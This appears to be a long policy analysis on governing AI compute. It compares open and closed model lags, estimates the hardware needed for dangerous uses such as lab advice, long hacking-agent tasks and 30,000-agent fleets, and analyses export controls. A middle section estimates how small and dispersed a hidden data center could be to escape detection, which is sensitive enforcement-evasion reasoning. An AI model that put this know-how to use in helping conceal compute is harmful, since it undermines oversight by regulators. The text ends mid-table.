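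The paper's own evidence is mixed. Models in a fixed price range quickly approached the best scores on MMLU-Pro. But in a comparison by number of parameters, which limits what a gaming card can run, the gap looked constant or even seemed to widen.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capability from spreading to everyone. They suggest much more monitoring, or rules on data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. Before a capability spreads, they see a "governance window" in which only large organizations have it and can learn to handle it safely.

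### What progress since 2025 suggests

The gap between open and closed models has not clearly narrowed since the paper appeared. It grew from about 7 ECI points to 8, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

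None of this tests the theory directly, because the ECI measures benchmark performance, not loss, and the companies behind leading open models have growing budgets, unlike the theory's meek developer. The frontier has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Gundlach and colleagues had said their model might not cover the new training methods, so the speed-up limits the theory's scope more than it refutes the theory.

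The warning about compute limits doesn't depend on open models catching up with the frontier. If they always stay exactly a year behind, they still gain each capability a year after it first appears at the frontier. A limit on computing power would keep that capability scarce only if it also stopped smaller developers from reaching it, or stopped everyone from releasing the weights.

### Why the lag can still protect

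The frontier keeps advancing while open models catch up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

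The frontier's lead is useful mainly where defenders can act on it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when organizations with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. If they don't, a model that trails the frontier is still dangerous when it is capable enough for the task, even though better models exist. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

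The lag probably gives more protection on long agent tasks than on short questions. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. A home user's hardware also generates tokens much more slowly, so the practical lag on such tasks is longer than the scores suggest.

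Developers can lengthen the lag by keeping weights private. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking, so the delay seems to have lasted about two months at most.

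If every developer permanently stopped publishing weights, the effect would be much larger, because the lag would grow by a month every month unless someone stole or leaked weights. A single developer could undo this by publishing a competitive model. A closed developer can also shorten the lag by distilling its own flagship and giving the result away, as Muse Glimmer's developer did.

Closed developers hold back models too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally and take months to release them, which gives Chinese developers time to catch up with the public versions. A lag measured from the public release therefore understates how long the closed developer has had the capability. A regulator who learned of the capability before release would have those extra months to prepare.

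### How an old model can improve

The lag also holds only if a downloaded model stays as capable as it was on release day. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can get more from a model without improving the model itself, by letting it do more computing for each answer, connecting it to tools and software that organize its work, or giving it access to restricted information.

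Extra computing can make up for a model's smaller size. Goemans and colleagues cite one such technique that let Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, match OpenAI's o3-mini, an otherwise much stronger reasoning model. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Generating more tokens strains consumer hardware, but small models can generate many answers in parallel. At the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, an RTX 5090 could write 64 answers of 2,000 tokens each to one question in less than half a minute. The owner would still need a way to pick or combine the good ones, which is easiest when a program can check the answers.

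Tools and software spread even more easily, because anyone can copy a good design once it is published. A model that could not complete a dangerous task at release might manage it a year later with better software around it, even if nobody trains or downloads a new model.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Many of the best demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and complex systems may help strong models more than weak ones. Frontier models benefit from the same techniques, so the techniques don't necessarily narrow the gap between old and new models. But they do increase what a given gaming card can do, which matters for a rule that prohibits a fixed level of capability.

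### How long a restriction holds

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available for unrestricted use within a year. That is a reasonable reading of the benchmark scores, but slightly too confident for real use. Open models' lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same is true of small models, their 7-month lag on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro becomes about 13 months, close to the 12 months on LM Arena and the 11 months on the ECI. A year is therefore a better planning figure for a gaming card, and perhaps six months for someone who can afford hardware for the largest open models. In both cases, the lag may be longer for long agent tasks.

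The lag is measured from when a capability first appears, so part of it passes before a rule takes effect. If the lag is one year and a government needs nine months to agree on a restriction, three months remain before a gaming card can run an equally capable model. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, home computers would already have the capability when it took effect, and the treaty could restrict only uses that need more speed or scale than those computers offer.

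These lags also describe the past. *How far behind are open models* explains that researchers can measure how old a frontier capability was when an open model matched it, but not how long today's best capabilities will remain exclusive. AISI similarly says the earlier lag doesn't predict whether future open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A regulator could start by assuming a one-year lag, but to learn when a restriction has stopped working, it would have to keep testing new small models for the restricted capability, with good tools and plenty of computing per answer.

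## Which uses need fast inference and which do not

A home machine can run a model roughly as capable as the frontier was a year earlier, but it runs that model slowly. How much the slowness matters depends on how many tokens a use takes and how soon the user needs them:

speed needed = tokens needed ÷ time available

Published figures suggest how widely this varies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) records how many tokens novices used during eight weeks of laboratory work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the token budget for one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports how many agents Anthropic ran at once in August 2026. The last row of the table assumes that each agent runs at 35 tokens per second, the slowest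 speed that Epoch AI treats as acceptable.

| Use | Example | Tokens | Time | Average tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for one person | Heaviest user in the laboratory trial | 1.4 million | 156 hours | 2.5 |
| A long task for one agent | One attempt on the simulated network | 100 million | about 10 hours | 2,800, mostly rereading |
| Mass use | 30,000 agents | 91 billion a day | nonstop | 1,050,000 |

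### Advice for one person

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with non-pathogenic materials. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

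Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the comparison is only weak evidence about whether models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

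Other results lean slightly in favor of the models. People who had them succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks after the trial estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but is consistent with a moderate benefit or none.

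The amount of text involved was small. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. At 5 tokens per second, the speed of the slow desktop described earlier, a model would need 78 hours to write all 1.4 million, half the time the heaviest user spent in the laboratory. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 23 prompts would mean 77 minutes of waiting in each four-hour session at that speed, or 8 minutes at the 48 tokens per second that CodeSOTA lists for a 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090.

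Faster answers probably wouldn't have changed the trial's result. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements better than text does. Participants also struggled to get correct answers on the task that required the models to analyze genetic sequences. But the trial didn't vary the models' speed, so it offers only indirect evidence.

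The models in the trial included Google's Gemini 2.5 series. Qwen 3.5 Flash has since matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its open version fits on an RTX 5090, a gaming card. The trial's result is therefore a rough guide to what a beginner could get from a model running on a gaming card in 2026. It is rough because a general index doesn't measure laboratory advice, and because most participants also uploaded images for the models to analyze.

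The study is a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using models, and someone with more expertise might recognize wrong answers and ask better questions. Newer models or specialized biology tools could also help more. On the other hand, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain, and didn't require participants to combine the steps into one complete project.

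### A long task for one agent

An agent that works alone uses far more tokens than a person asking questions, because it rereads its earlier work at every step. Frontier models can now complete some tasks that would take a person more than a working day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put the limit on task length for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

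The token budgets AISI publishes for its hacking tests are a useful measure of what such tasks need. In its shorter tests, a model must find and exploit one weakness in a self-contained system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, these tests are capped at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Even with that cap, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, and each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens on its harder single challenges.

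With a limit of 100 million tokens, an early version of Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. AISI expects models to do even better with more tokens.

In its best attempt with 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, completed 22 of the 32 steps in about 10 hours, at a cost of about $80 (AISI's technical paper, cited in Bowley (2026), *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*). Those 22 steps make up less than half of the time a human would need for all 32, because the remaining steps were harder.

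Most of the 100 million tokens used in 10 hours were almost certainly earlier text that the model read again. They cost $80, or $0.80 per million, which is a fifth of what Moonshot charges for text written by Kimi K2.6. A home machine is far too slow to write 100 million tokens in 10 hours, but rereading text takes little computation if the machine has kept it in its cache.

If the agent's requests resembled the median one in AgentX, 100 million tokens would cover about 700 requests, with only 310,000 written tokens. At about 32 seconds per request, the M5 Max laptop from the earlier example would finish in just over 6 hours, not counting time spent running tools. Without its cache, it would have to reread everything at every step and would need about 45 hours. Long texts would slow it further, but even at a fifth of those speeds it would finish within ten days.

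The token budget alone therefore doesn't rule out running a long task on home hardware. But the laptop in this example runs a 27-billion-parameter model, while AISI's successes came from models whose weights aren't public. GLM-5.2, an open model too large for any gaming card, stalled partway through the same network. AISI's results show how many tokens a very capable model needs for such a task, but they don't show that a small model could do it with the same number.

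The tests on simulated networks are also weak evidence about attacks on real targets. The networks are small and weakly defended, with no active defenders. The model starts with access to them and isn't penalized for triggering an alarm. AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Thirty thousand agents

Some uses matter only at scale, such as the disinformation farms, large hacking operations and unsafe research hidden from the public that Baker and colleagues mention. AI research has the best published numbers of any use. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard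 to tell by how much.

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second, together they write about 1 million tokens per second. An operator using RTX 5090s would need one card per agent, or fewer if several agents can share a card.

| | One agent per card | Ten agents per card |
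|---|---|---|
| Cards | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Price of the cards, at $4,700 each | $141 million | $14 million |
| Power, at 575 watts each | 17 MW | 1.7 MW |
| Electricity per day, at $0.12 per kWh | $50,000 | $5,000 |

These figures leave out cooling, staff, the computers that hold the cards, and the chips that AI researchers need for their experiments.

A 32-billion-parameter model reaches about 48 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, which is fast enough for one agent per card. Ten agents per card would need 350 tokens per second. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model exceeded that speed with prompts of 8,000 tokens but not with 16,000. The cheaper fleet, with ten agents per card, therefore requires a much smaller model and agents that work with short texts.

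The estimate of 1 million tokens per second may be too high. Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, which is about one every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents. If a typical decision involves 444 written tokens, as in AgentX, each agent averages 5 to 6 tokens per second, because it spends much of its time waiting for tools or reading. Ten agents could then share a card that writes 55 tokens per second. But memory would still be a problem, because with a 32-billion-parameter model on the card, each agent would have room for at most about 10,000 tokens of cache, well below the average input in AA-AgentPerf.

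Above all, these cards would run a weaker model. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. A gaming-card model that trails the frontier by a year would be comparable to a model from August 2025, so 30,000 copies might lead hardly any of this work. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic devised and applied the measure itself, and its software and working habits probably also changed over those months. But the steep rise suggests that a fleet of gaming cards can't make up for a year's lag just by matching the number of agents.

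A fleet of weaker agents could still do simpler work in bulk, such as writing messages to many people. An 8-billion-parameter model may be good enough for that, and gaming cards are most efficient at work like short messages.

### When patience or more machines can replace speed

Someone with slow hardware can wait longer for an answer or use more machines. Waiting works when the answer isn't needed by a particular time. The novice in the laboratory has weeks of physical work to do anyway, so a slow answer rarely delays the project.

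More machines help when the work divides into parts that don't depend on each other. A job often contains some parts that do and some that don't, so its total time is:

time = work that must happen in order + (work that can be divided ÷ number of machines)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one gaming card, including 20 hours of steps that each need the previous step's result. Splitting the rest across ten cards cuts the total to 28 hours, and a hundred cards cut it to just under 21. A thousand cards still need slightly more than 20 hours, and only a faster machine can get the total below 20. The sub-agents in AgentX show that some agent work can be split up, but each sub-agent still has to take its own steps in order.

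Separate attempts at the same task are easy to divide among machines. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, as the early version of Mythos Preview did on the simulated network, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. A laptop that needs 7 hours per attempt would take 28 hours to make all four, while four such laptops would take 7 hours. Retrying is less attractive against a real target, because a failed attempt may alert its defenders.

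Running a model for longer also helps a weak model less than a strong one. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. If a small model lacks a necessary skill, running it for another week may produce only more failed attempts.

Slow hardware can be useless for a task with a deadline, even when the model is good enough. In Epoch AI's example, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks, which had to be finished before users received the updates. If an update reaches everyone in a day, an agent that needs 45 hours is too late. Extra machines could work on other fixes at the same time, but they couldn't finish this one sooner unless the work can be divided. A public-facing service has a deadline for every request, since few customers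 will wait an hour for an answer.

Speed also matters relative to an opponent. A defender with a data center and a better model can search its own software for weaknesses and repair them before a slower attacker finds them. But if a company never installs updates, even a slow attacker has as much time as it needs.

### How large a use must be to matter

These differences explain much of the disagreement about how far verification should reach. Baker and colleagues defend their threshold of thousands of chips used for months by arguing that large-scale AI brings unique risks and is more practical to verify. Checking small uses would intrude on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, because inspectors who rely on samples and estimates may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. Baker and colleagues add that a limited scope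 can protect the public from government overreach.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar conclusion about a system in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip enforces or proves compliance. They expect malicious actors could still get small amounts of unverified computing power, but they think this probably wouldn't stop the system from governing the most powerful models, which they consider the most significant source of risk to international security.

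Critics doubt that the most serious misuse has to be large-scale. Ansari argues that compressing models to run on consumer hardware changes where the threat arises and where a regulator could intervene. He also cites Alexander, who argues that very capable open-weight models make control through a few large computing providers partly obsolete. A rule that applies only to those providers would leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned.

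Some of the evidence for this criticism comes from researchers on the other side of the debate. Baker and colleagues concede that it is "not clear" that frontier AI has to run at scale to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker would have to tamper with many chips to get around rules on developing AI, but only a few to break rules on using or fine-tuning it, and perhaps just one to steal a powerful model.

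The critics are right about quantities. One person's advice and one agent's long task each fit on a single machine, so a threshold of thousands of chips excludes them by design. The threshold also misses some mass uses. Together, 30,000 gaming cards have about as much memory bandwidth as 6,700 of the chips used in GB200 racks, and they would count as large-scale if one organization controlled them all, even in many locations. The version with 3,000 cards matches fewer than 700 such chips and probably wouldn't count, nor would the roughly three GB200 racks that could generate 1 million tokens per second in the best case. Baker and colleagues' scope fits the development of frontier models and their deployment to very large numbers of users.

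It is less certain whether the excluded uses are dangerous. In the biology trial, models at about the level a gaming card can now run gave beginners at most a modest benefit. The models that took over AISI's simulated network are closed, so they cannot be run at home. The gap is therefore more serious for capabilities that home-runnable models will have later than for those shown in published evidence today.

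Verification also depends on whether the model's weights are still secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps and security features in chips might verify even small uses of a frontier model, as long as its weights stay encrypted and only chips with the same protections can decrypt them. A single request for dangerous advice would then have to run on a monitored chip. This can't work for a model whose weights are already public. The other layers of verification they propose are unlikely to help with small uses either, since a small operation involves few people who might disclose it and its power use can fall within a meter's margin of error.

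## How faster data-center chips change what enforcement can catch

Running 30,000 agents takes thousands of gaming cards but perhaps only three GB200 racks, so an organization that wants to run them in secret has good reason to hide data-center chips instead of buying gaming cards. Each new generation of chips produces more tokens, so the same secret work needs fewer chips and a smaller building. But a company or country that breaks a rule also has more to lose if others cut it off from faster chips.

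### How small a hidden data center can be

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a data center needs cooling equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare how conspicuous that equipment is at three sizes.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
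| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above. A site a tenth of that size has the same kind of rooftop equipment as a supermarket. The smallest fits inside a 12-meter container.

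Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that this limit comes from a single public study of a program that recognizes data centers. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the range from 3.2 to 10 MW is untested. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public literature describes, so smaller sites might be detectable with more effort.

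The untested range matters because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with the 1 kilowatt in the table. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of average hardware might therefore draw only 7 megawatts.

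Electricity records have a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to examine one by one. By the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 0.1 MW data center. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night, so even high power use doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips.

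Sales records can show who bought chips without showing where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but located only 15% of the total in its search for large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would then have roughly a million chips, a limit far too high to rule out small clusters.

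All these estimates assume that the operator isn't trying to hide. A determined operator might, for example, put the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers and a large electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied concealment.

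### Thirty thousand agents on hidden racks

30,000 agents writing 35 tokens per second each produce 1.05 million tokens per second. The number of racks this takes depends on how much text the agents read. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs. With 128,000-token inputs, a rack produces only about 10,400 tokens per second, based on dividing the estimated worldwide total of 500 million by the 48,000 racks sold.

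Converting these racks to H100-equivalents allows a comparison with the detection limit. Epoch AI attributes roughly 40% of the world's AI arithmetic to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips. The world total is just over 15 million H100-equivalents, so each of these chips equals nearly two H100s, which the table rounds to two.

| Input per request | Racks | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
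| 8,000 tokens | 3 | 216 | about 430 |
| 128,000 tokens | 101 | about 7,300 | about 14,500 |

The two fleets produce the same amount of text, but they fall on opposite sides of the detection limit. Three racks need no more cooling than many offices, while inspectors would probably notice a hundred racks in one building unless the owner disguised the building. The conversion is rough, but any value between 1.4 and 4.6 H100-equivalents per chip gives the same result.

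The small fleet is realistic. NVIDIA's benchmark page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists 486,141 tokens per second for a single GB200 rack running DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model. The model and test are different, but the result suggests that 400,000 tokens per second isn't wildly optimistic.

The estimate of a hundred racks is probably too high, because it leaves out the cached input that coding agents reuse, more than 95% of the total in the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded. With reuse, the rack spends most of its time reading caches instead of filling them, and the estimate changes as follows:

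1. At 35 tokens per second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each step of writing. About 5 of these go to the fixed delay that Epoch AI estimated from real tests.
2. In the remaining 23.6 milliseconds, at 30% of its rated bandwidth, the rack can read about 4.1 TB.
3. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 0.5 TB of that. The other 3.6 TB is enough to read the caches of about 800 agents, at 4.5 GB each.
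4. Thirty thousand agents therefore need about 38 racks, or roughly 5,500 H100-equivalents.

In this calculation, the long-text fleet falls below 10,000 H100-equivalents, where detection is much harder. Speculative decoding, which the calculation leaves out, would reduce the number further.

Measurements on real hardware show how quickly such a fleet has shrunk. The news site Forkast reports how many agents per megawatt each system ran on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark at 20 tokens per second per agent. Dividing 30,000 agents by that figure gives the megawatts needed to run them.

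| Hardware | Agents per megawatt | Power for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 rack | 91,507 | 0.33 MW |
| NVIDIA H200 | about 4,600 | 6.6 MW |
| AMD MI355X server | 3,551 | 8.4 MW |

The fleet would need a site approaching the 10 MW limit if it ran on the older H200 chips, but on GB300 racks it would draw only about three times as much power as the container-sized site. The gap may be smaller in practice, since no manufacturer submitted the H200 or AMD setups. But even if careful tuning made the H200 five times as efficient, it would still need four times as much power as the GB300.

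A violator can also spread a fleet over several buildings. Training a large model on scattered chips is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data. But a single GB200 rack has enough memory for its own copy of Kimi K2.6, so racks can serve different agents without communicating. A violator could put one rack in each of a hundred buildings, with about 140 H100-equivalents per building and nothing unusual on the roof. The operation would still need many purchases and staff, so inspectors might have a better chance of finding it through sales records or a whistleblower than through satellite images.

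### Why arithmetic speed is a poor measure of inference

The H100-equivalent counts only arithmetic, so a rule that caps H100-equivalents limits inference only indirectly and allows more of it as chips improve in other ways.

Epoch AI introduced an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, says the index compares inference hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at the same time if each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Such a request requires a lot of memory and a lot of reading from it, but relatively little arithmetic. The index also accounts for whether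 a chip can calculate with fewer bits.

By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, although its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. A hidden operation that needed 10,000 H200s could therefore run on about 1,250 GB300s. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's next chip, the VR200, to have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, which would cut the number needed to fewer than 600.

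On November 18, Epoch AI applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. This produced the growth figures given earlier, 4.6 times for inference by agents and 2.6 times for 8-bit computing, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The 90% range for the inference figure is 4.2 to 5.1 times, which accounts for uncertainty about how many chips companies shipped and how they set them up.

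Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so the average H100-equivalent could do 77% more of this work than a year earlier. A regulator who had set a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025 would have needed to lower it to about 565 by mid-2026 to allow the same amount of inference. The gap is larger for an owner of only the newest chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, provided 73% of the world's agent capacity but 50% of its arithmetic. Per unit of arithmetic, they could serve 2.7 times as many agents as other chips could.

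The direction of the error in H100-equivalents is clearer than its size, because the index measures theoretical hardware performance rather than performance with real software. In a test with Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If other chips fall short by the same proportion, the comparisons still hold, but older chips with mature software might come closer to their predictions. The results also depend on the workload, because arithmetic matters more when agents send a lot of new text. In May, Epoch AI used a different model and found that inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long texts.

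A formula that combines arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would also miss some improvements. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack and the same memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 2.83 times the throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra gain to the GB300's larger memory, which lets operators arrange the model in ways that don't fit on the older rack.

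Comparing chips from different manufacturers is even harder. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of FuriosaAI, whose chip uses a basic operation that does more computing for each piece of data than a graphics chip's does. One FLOP therefore represents a different amount of useful work on each chip. The essay also points out that memory bandwidth is a good measure only if the processor has to fetch its data from separate memory chips, as graphics processors do.

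If a regulator limited chips by how many tokens they produce in a standard test, rather than by their specifications, a chip could be under the limit when sold and exceed it after a software update. NVIDIA reports that two months of software improvements cut the cost of running a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens.

### The H20 and export controls

The United States ran into this problem with the H20, an NVIDIA chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory. Export rules limited a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. The H20 stayed below both limits, so NVIDIA could sell it to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the H100. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reported in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, though much weaker at training.

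The H20's low arithmetic speed slows decode only a little but slows prefill more, so its advantage should shrink or disappear when users send long new prompts.

The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. The government could restrict every data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory, if it already restricts that memory when sold separately. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the measurements that determine whether a chip needs a license. The think tank considered the second option more flexible because officials could easily adjust the limit. A bandwidth limit would also have caught the H20, but it wouldn't catch every improvement, as the GB300's gain from larger memory shows.

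Shortly after the proposal appeared, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had told it the exports broke a different rule, which forbids sending chips to China for use in supercomputers above a certain size. IFP had calculated that to stay within that rule, the buyers would need around 500 data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s. It considered this unlikely because AI data centers benefit so much from scale. This argument is strongest for training, because a company that wanted the chips only to answer customers' questions could more easily divide them among many sites.

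### What a violator loses without monitored chips

Faster data-center chips give governments more leverage over violators they can cut off from those chips. A violator would have to use slower hardware, and its losses would grow with the difference in speed. In late 2025, NVIDIA put the cost of inference on a GB200 rack at just over $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $1.56 on the H200. This is the manufacturer's own comparison and probably a favorable one. At those prices, a company that produces a trillion tokens a day would pay over $500 million more each year if it had to use H200s.

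Cutting off access deters a violation if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that inspectors discover the violation, L is what the violator would lose with its access, and G is what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a company could gain $20 million from a banned service. If losing access would cost it $100 million, inspectors need at least a 20% chance of catching it. If faster chips raise that loss to $400 million, 5% is enough.

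But faster chips also make hidden sites smaller, which lowers the probability of detection, p. If a site shrinks from a size that satellites usually find to one they usually miss, p could easily fall by more than the loss from being caught, L, rises. The violator's gain might also grow, since each hidden chip produces more. Whether faster chips strengthen deterrence overall therefore depends on whether inspectors have sources of information that work regardless of the site's size, such as staff who might report it.

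Deterrence of this kind also requires the violator to depend on monitored chips for other work, as most large AI companies do. The head of DeepSeek, quoted by IFP, said that money had never been a problem for the company but bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek still trained leading models on the less powerful chips it could legally buy. China's own chips are another alternative, though Huawei's best chip in 2025 reportedly had about 60% of the H100's inference performance. As such alternatives improve, the threat of losing access to American chips weakens.

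The more valuable the chips are, the more people will pay to smuggle them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. $3 billion would buy almost 90,000 H100s at their launch price of $34,000. That many chips would be hard to hide in one place, but they could supply hundreds of sites with a few hundred each.

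Losing access to data-center chips is hardly a threat to someone who needs only a few tokens and can wait for them, because that person could run a model at home instead, more slowly and with some loss of quality. The heaviest user in the biology trial used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $5.60 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K2.6. Losing access matters more for an agent's long task, especially one with a deadline.

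For private use, the size of the loss doesn't matter. If inspectors can't detect what someone runs at home, p is zero, and so is p × L. Someone who relies on a paid AI service for their job might have a lot to lose, but the threat of losing it deters them only if they think someone could find out.

### When checks push users to other hardware

Checks on monitored chips affect lawful users too. If the checks make inference slower, more expensive or less private, some of these users will buy their own hardware, and inspectors will see less of what people do with AI. A user who chooses by cost stays on monitored chips as long as

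m × (1 + k) + b < u

Here m is the price of a million tokens on monitored chips without checks, and k is the fraction by which the checks raise that price. The term b is what the user would pay to avoid the other burdens, such as delays and lost privacy, and u is the cost of a million tokens on unmonitored hardware. The break-even point is where the two sides are equal. A check that cuts throughput by 20% raises the cost per token by 25%, because the same hardware produces only 80% as many tokens.

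The table gives the break-even point for Kimi K2.6, ignoring other burdens. It uses the earlier cost estimates for a rack and for the largest Mac Studio running at 40 tokens per second.

| Monitored price (m) | Unmonitored cost (u) | Throughput loss at break-even |
|---|---|---|
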